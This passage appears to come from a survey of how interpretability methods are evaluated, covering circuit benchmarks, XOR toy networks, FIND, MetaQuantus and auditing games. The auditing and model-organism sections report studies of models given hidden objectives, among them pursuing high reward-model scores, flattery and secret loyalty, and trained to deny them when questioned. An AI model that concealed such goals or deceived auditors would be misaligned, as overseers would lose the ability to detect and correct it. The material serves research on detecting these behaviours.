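MIB can also test one claim about a mechanism when the rest of the mechanism is unknown. For example, a language model that adds 17 and 25 may keep track of whether to carry a 1. Researchers pick the activations that supposedly hold the carry and replace them with those from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the claim is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. On Llama, the best method got the predicted answer in 65% of such swaps at its best layer. The figure was 84% when the swapped activations were supposed to hold the position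 of the right answer in a multiple-choice science question. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons.

A score of 65% might mean that the model only partly works this way, or that the method missed part of the carry. The test also leaves out every example where the model gets the original or the replacement question wrong, so a high score would be evidence only about how the model works when it answers correctly.

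### More than one correct answer

Grading a method against a planted circuit assumes that the model contains only one correct answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could build XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways, for instance as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

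The researchers searched for mechanisms in the two usual ways. First, they started with circuits, running every possible subset of the network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate that fitted its inputs, and found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Second, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They found 159 placements, including some for each algorithm, in which swapping values had exactly the predicted effect.

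Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit-based explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four reduced it no further. In a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

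The easy task inflates these counts. XOR has only four distinct inputs and a one-bit output, so a circuit needs to get just four cases right. The search that began with circuits also didn't include tests under interventions. The search that began with algorithms did include them, and it still found 159 answers.

One reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the model. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and give identical predictions. This is a good reply if the explanations agree on everything people want to predict, but explanations that fit all the tests so far may still predict different results for the next intervention.

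Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for all of the model's states and justify leaving any part out. InterpBench's strictness loss enforces something similar. This gives better reason to think its planted answers are the only correct ones about which components matter, but it doesn't settle how each component works. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves ties. Large models may have fewer valid explanations than these toy networks, but Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects this needs to show why.

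### Functions with known descriptions

Researchers can test written descriptions against a known answer without building a network. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides over 2,000 functions with known behaviour, including formulas, operations on text such as reversing a word, and imitation neurons. The imitation neurons use a language model instructed to score how closely a word relates to a topic. An automated investigator chooses inputs, sees the outputs and describes the function.

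Some functions have added noise or an exception to make them harder. For example, a function might return a country's capital, but return "undefined" for countries in Asia. Such exceptions imitate the rare behaviour that a narrow explanation leaves out.

A second language model scores each description by using it to pick which of three input–output pairs fits the function, so guessing gives 33%. For formulas and text operations, the investigator also writes code, which the researchers run and compare with the original function. GPT-4, the best investigator in 2023, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. On text operations, it scored 82% on the multiple-choice test, but its code exactly matched the original function's outputs only 23% of the time. The wrong options usually come from unrelated functions, so even a vague description can be enough to rule them out.

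The multiple-choice test can also give high scores to incomplete explanations. When a function has an exception, only two of the ten test items come from it, so a description that never mentions the exception can still get eight right. Knowing the correct answer doesn't make a metric valid if few test items cover the part of the function that is hard to find.

GPT-4 often missed small exceptions, partly because it tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog". On the imitation neurons, its score rose from 56% to 89% when the researchers gave it a starting list of two relevant words and eight distractors. Current models would probably search better. But these functions have no inner workings to examine, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can describe behaviour it is free to probe.

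### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a behaviour into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In an early example, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the system that rated its answers during training. Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped them.

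In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The models tended to confess when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using two methods of different strength. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

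The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a model, uses one extra tool and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess is right. With ten guesses it can succeed by luck, especially when the failing is a common one such as flattery, so comparing the result with chat alone is more informative than the success rate itself.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
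| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many openings for the model's own answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's responses, not its internals. A helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results. Tools that read or edit activations helped on some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing it. The rate stayed at about 34% on models that learned the behaviour from example conversations.

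Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can do well when tested alone without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, couldn't tell useful output from noise, or had the evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. A metric that only checks whether a tool's output contains the answer will therefore overrate how much the tool helps an investigation.

### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

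Training on a narrow topic can leave obvious traces. Earlier work found that the activations of some models with planted behaviours revealed their training topic even on unrelated text. Ordinary models develop unwanted behaviours during much more varied training, so tools that do well in auditing games may rely on traces that natural behaviours don't leave.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters by using seven methods to plant the same behaviours in models. These behaviours included treating false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. The researchers adjusted each method so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they worked the behaviour into the original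 data for one stage of the model's training instead of adding it afterwards.

An activation oracle could reveal the quirk much more easily in some models than in others, and no ranking of the training methods held for every quirk, tool and base model. The realistic method usually produced some of the hardest models to read. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so the variation wasn't just due to chance in training.

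Copying a quirk from one model to another made it even harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues trained new models on the answers of models that already had the quirk. An investigator using activation oracles succeeded 16.3% of the time on the copies, compared with 41.1% on the originals. One possible reason is that the originals' training data had an unnatural style that left a trace separate from the quirk, while the copies were trained only on the originals' ordinary answers.

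These experiments show that planted behaviours can be artificially easy to find, but they don't show how hard natural ones are to find. The models had only about a billion parameters, the quirks were harmless, and even the realistic method involves planting the behaviour.

Planting a behaviour in a model can also make that behaviour harder to read. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting often damages the rest of the model. One set of models, trained to give yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, gave no reasons when asked to explain them. The researchers retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method. The logit lens, which converts activations directly into likely next words, tended to become most useful for finding the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most.

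Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in 19 of the models with quirks about cakes, food and submarines. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A model that acquired a behaviour in a realistic way therefore tends to hide it, but a model that is realistic in how well it still works seems easier to read with the logit lens. Neither result shows whether planted models are easier or harder to interpret overall.

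To repair the damage, they propose averaging the planted model's weights with those of the model it came from:

W = (1 − q) W_base + q W_planted

Setting q to 1 leaves the planted model unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the behaviour. Researchers look for a value in between that keeps the behaviour and restores most of the general abilities. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in many ways, including copies, and matching how often the models show the behaviour. Both remedies make auditing games fairer, but neither supplies a natural behaviour for comparison.

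### Testing a metric without a planted answer

Testing metrics directly on ordinary models avoids the problem of transfer, but the test is weaker. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, introduced MetaQuantus, a test of this kind for metrics that score saliency maps. A metric's score should stay stable when a change is too small to affect the model's prediction, and should change when the prediction is disrupted.

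1. Explain the model's predictions on a set of images with several methods, and score all the explanations with the metric.
2. Make a harmless change, either by adding slight noise to the images or by slightly altering the model's weights. The predicted class must stay the same. Explain and score everything again, and repeat this several times.
3. Do the same with a disruptive change, large enough to alter the predicted class.
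4. Calculate four numbers from 0 to 1. For harmless changes, these are the average p-value from a test of whether the scores shifted, and how often each explanation method kept its rank. For disruptive changes, they are 1 minus the average p-value, and how often the score got worse.
5. Average the four numbers.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ten metrics had average scores between 0.48 and 0.70. Even an excellent metric would score about 0.875 rather than 1, because if harmless changes cause only random shifts, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5.

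A null-baseline metric that scored explanations at random would get about 0.5 on three of the numbers. Each of the three explanation methods used on ImageNet would keep its rank a third of the time, so the average would be about 0.46. Faithfulness Correlation, the lowest scorer, was hardly more consistent than random scoring on these images. It got 0.48, and explanation methods kept their rank under it in 33% to 34% of cases.

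Hedström and colleagues say that MetaQuantus measures a metric's reliability and can't measure its validity. A metric that ignored the explanation and reported the model's confidence in its original prediction would barely move under harmless changes and fall under disruptive ones, so it should score well on MetaQuantus. MetaQuantus can rule out a bad metric on a real model, but researchers still need cases where the correct explanation is known to confirm that a metric is valid.

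### What would show that results carry over

In the auditing results, tools that helped on models trained with documents mostly didn't help on models trained with example conversations. If an advantage disappears when researchers plant the same behaviour in another way, there is little reason to expect it to hold for a behaviour nobody planted. A ranking of tools would first need to stay the same across training methods and base models.

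Researchers would then need natural behaviours whose causes they had established without the tools. If the cause is in the prompt, they can edit the prompt and see whether the behaviour stops, as CHIVE does. If they suspect the training data, they can retrain an open model without that data. Next, they would publish the tools' ranking on planted models and give the same tools to investigators who don't know the causes. Results would carry over if the tools that did best on planted models also did best on natural behaviours, and if investigators using them beat an investigator who had only the transcript. CHIVE is the closest anyone has come to this test, but the kinds of tools that had helped in auditing games gave no improvement in CHIVE.

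An equivalent test for circuit metrics would use the metric that worked best on models with planted mechanisms to choose between circuits in an ordinary model, then check whether the chosen circuit better predicts the effects of new interventions. Either test would need enough tools or metrics to rank, because two rankings of three would match by chance one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for rankings of five.
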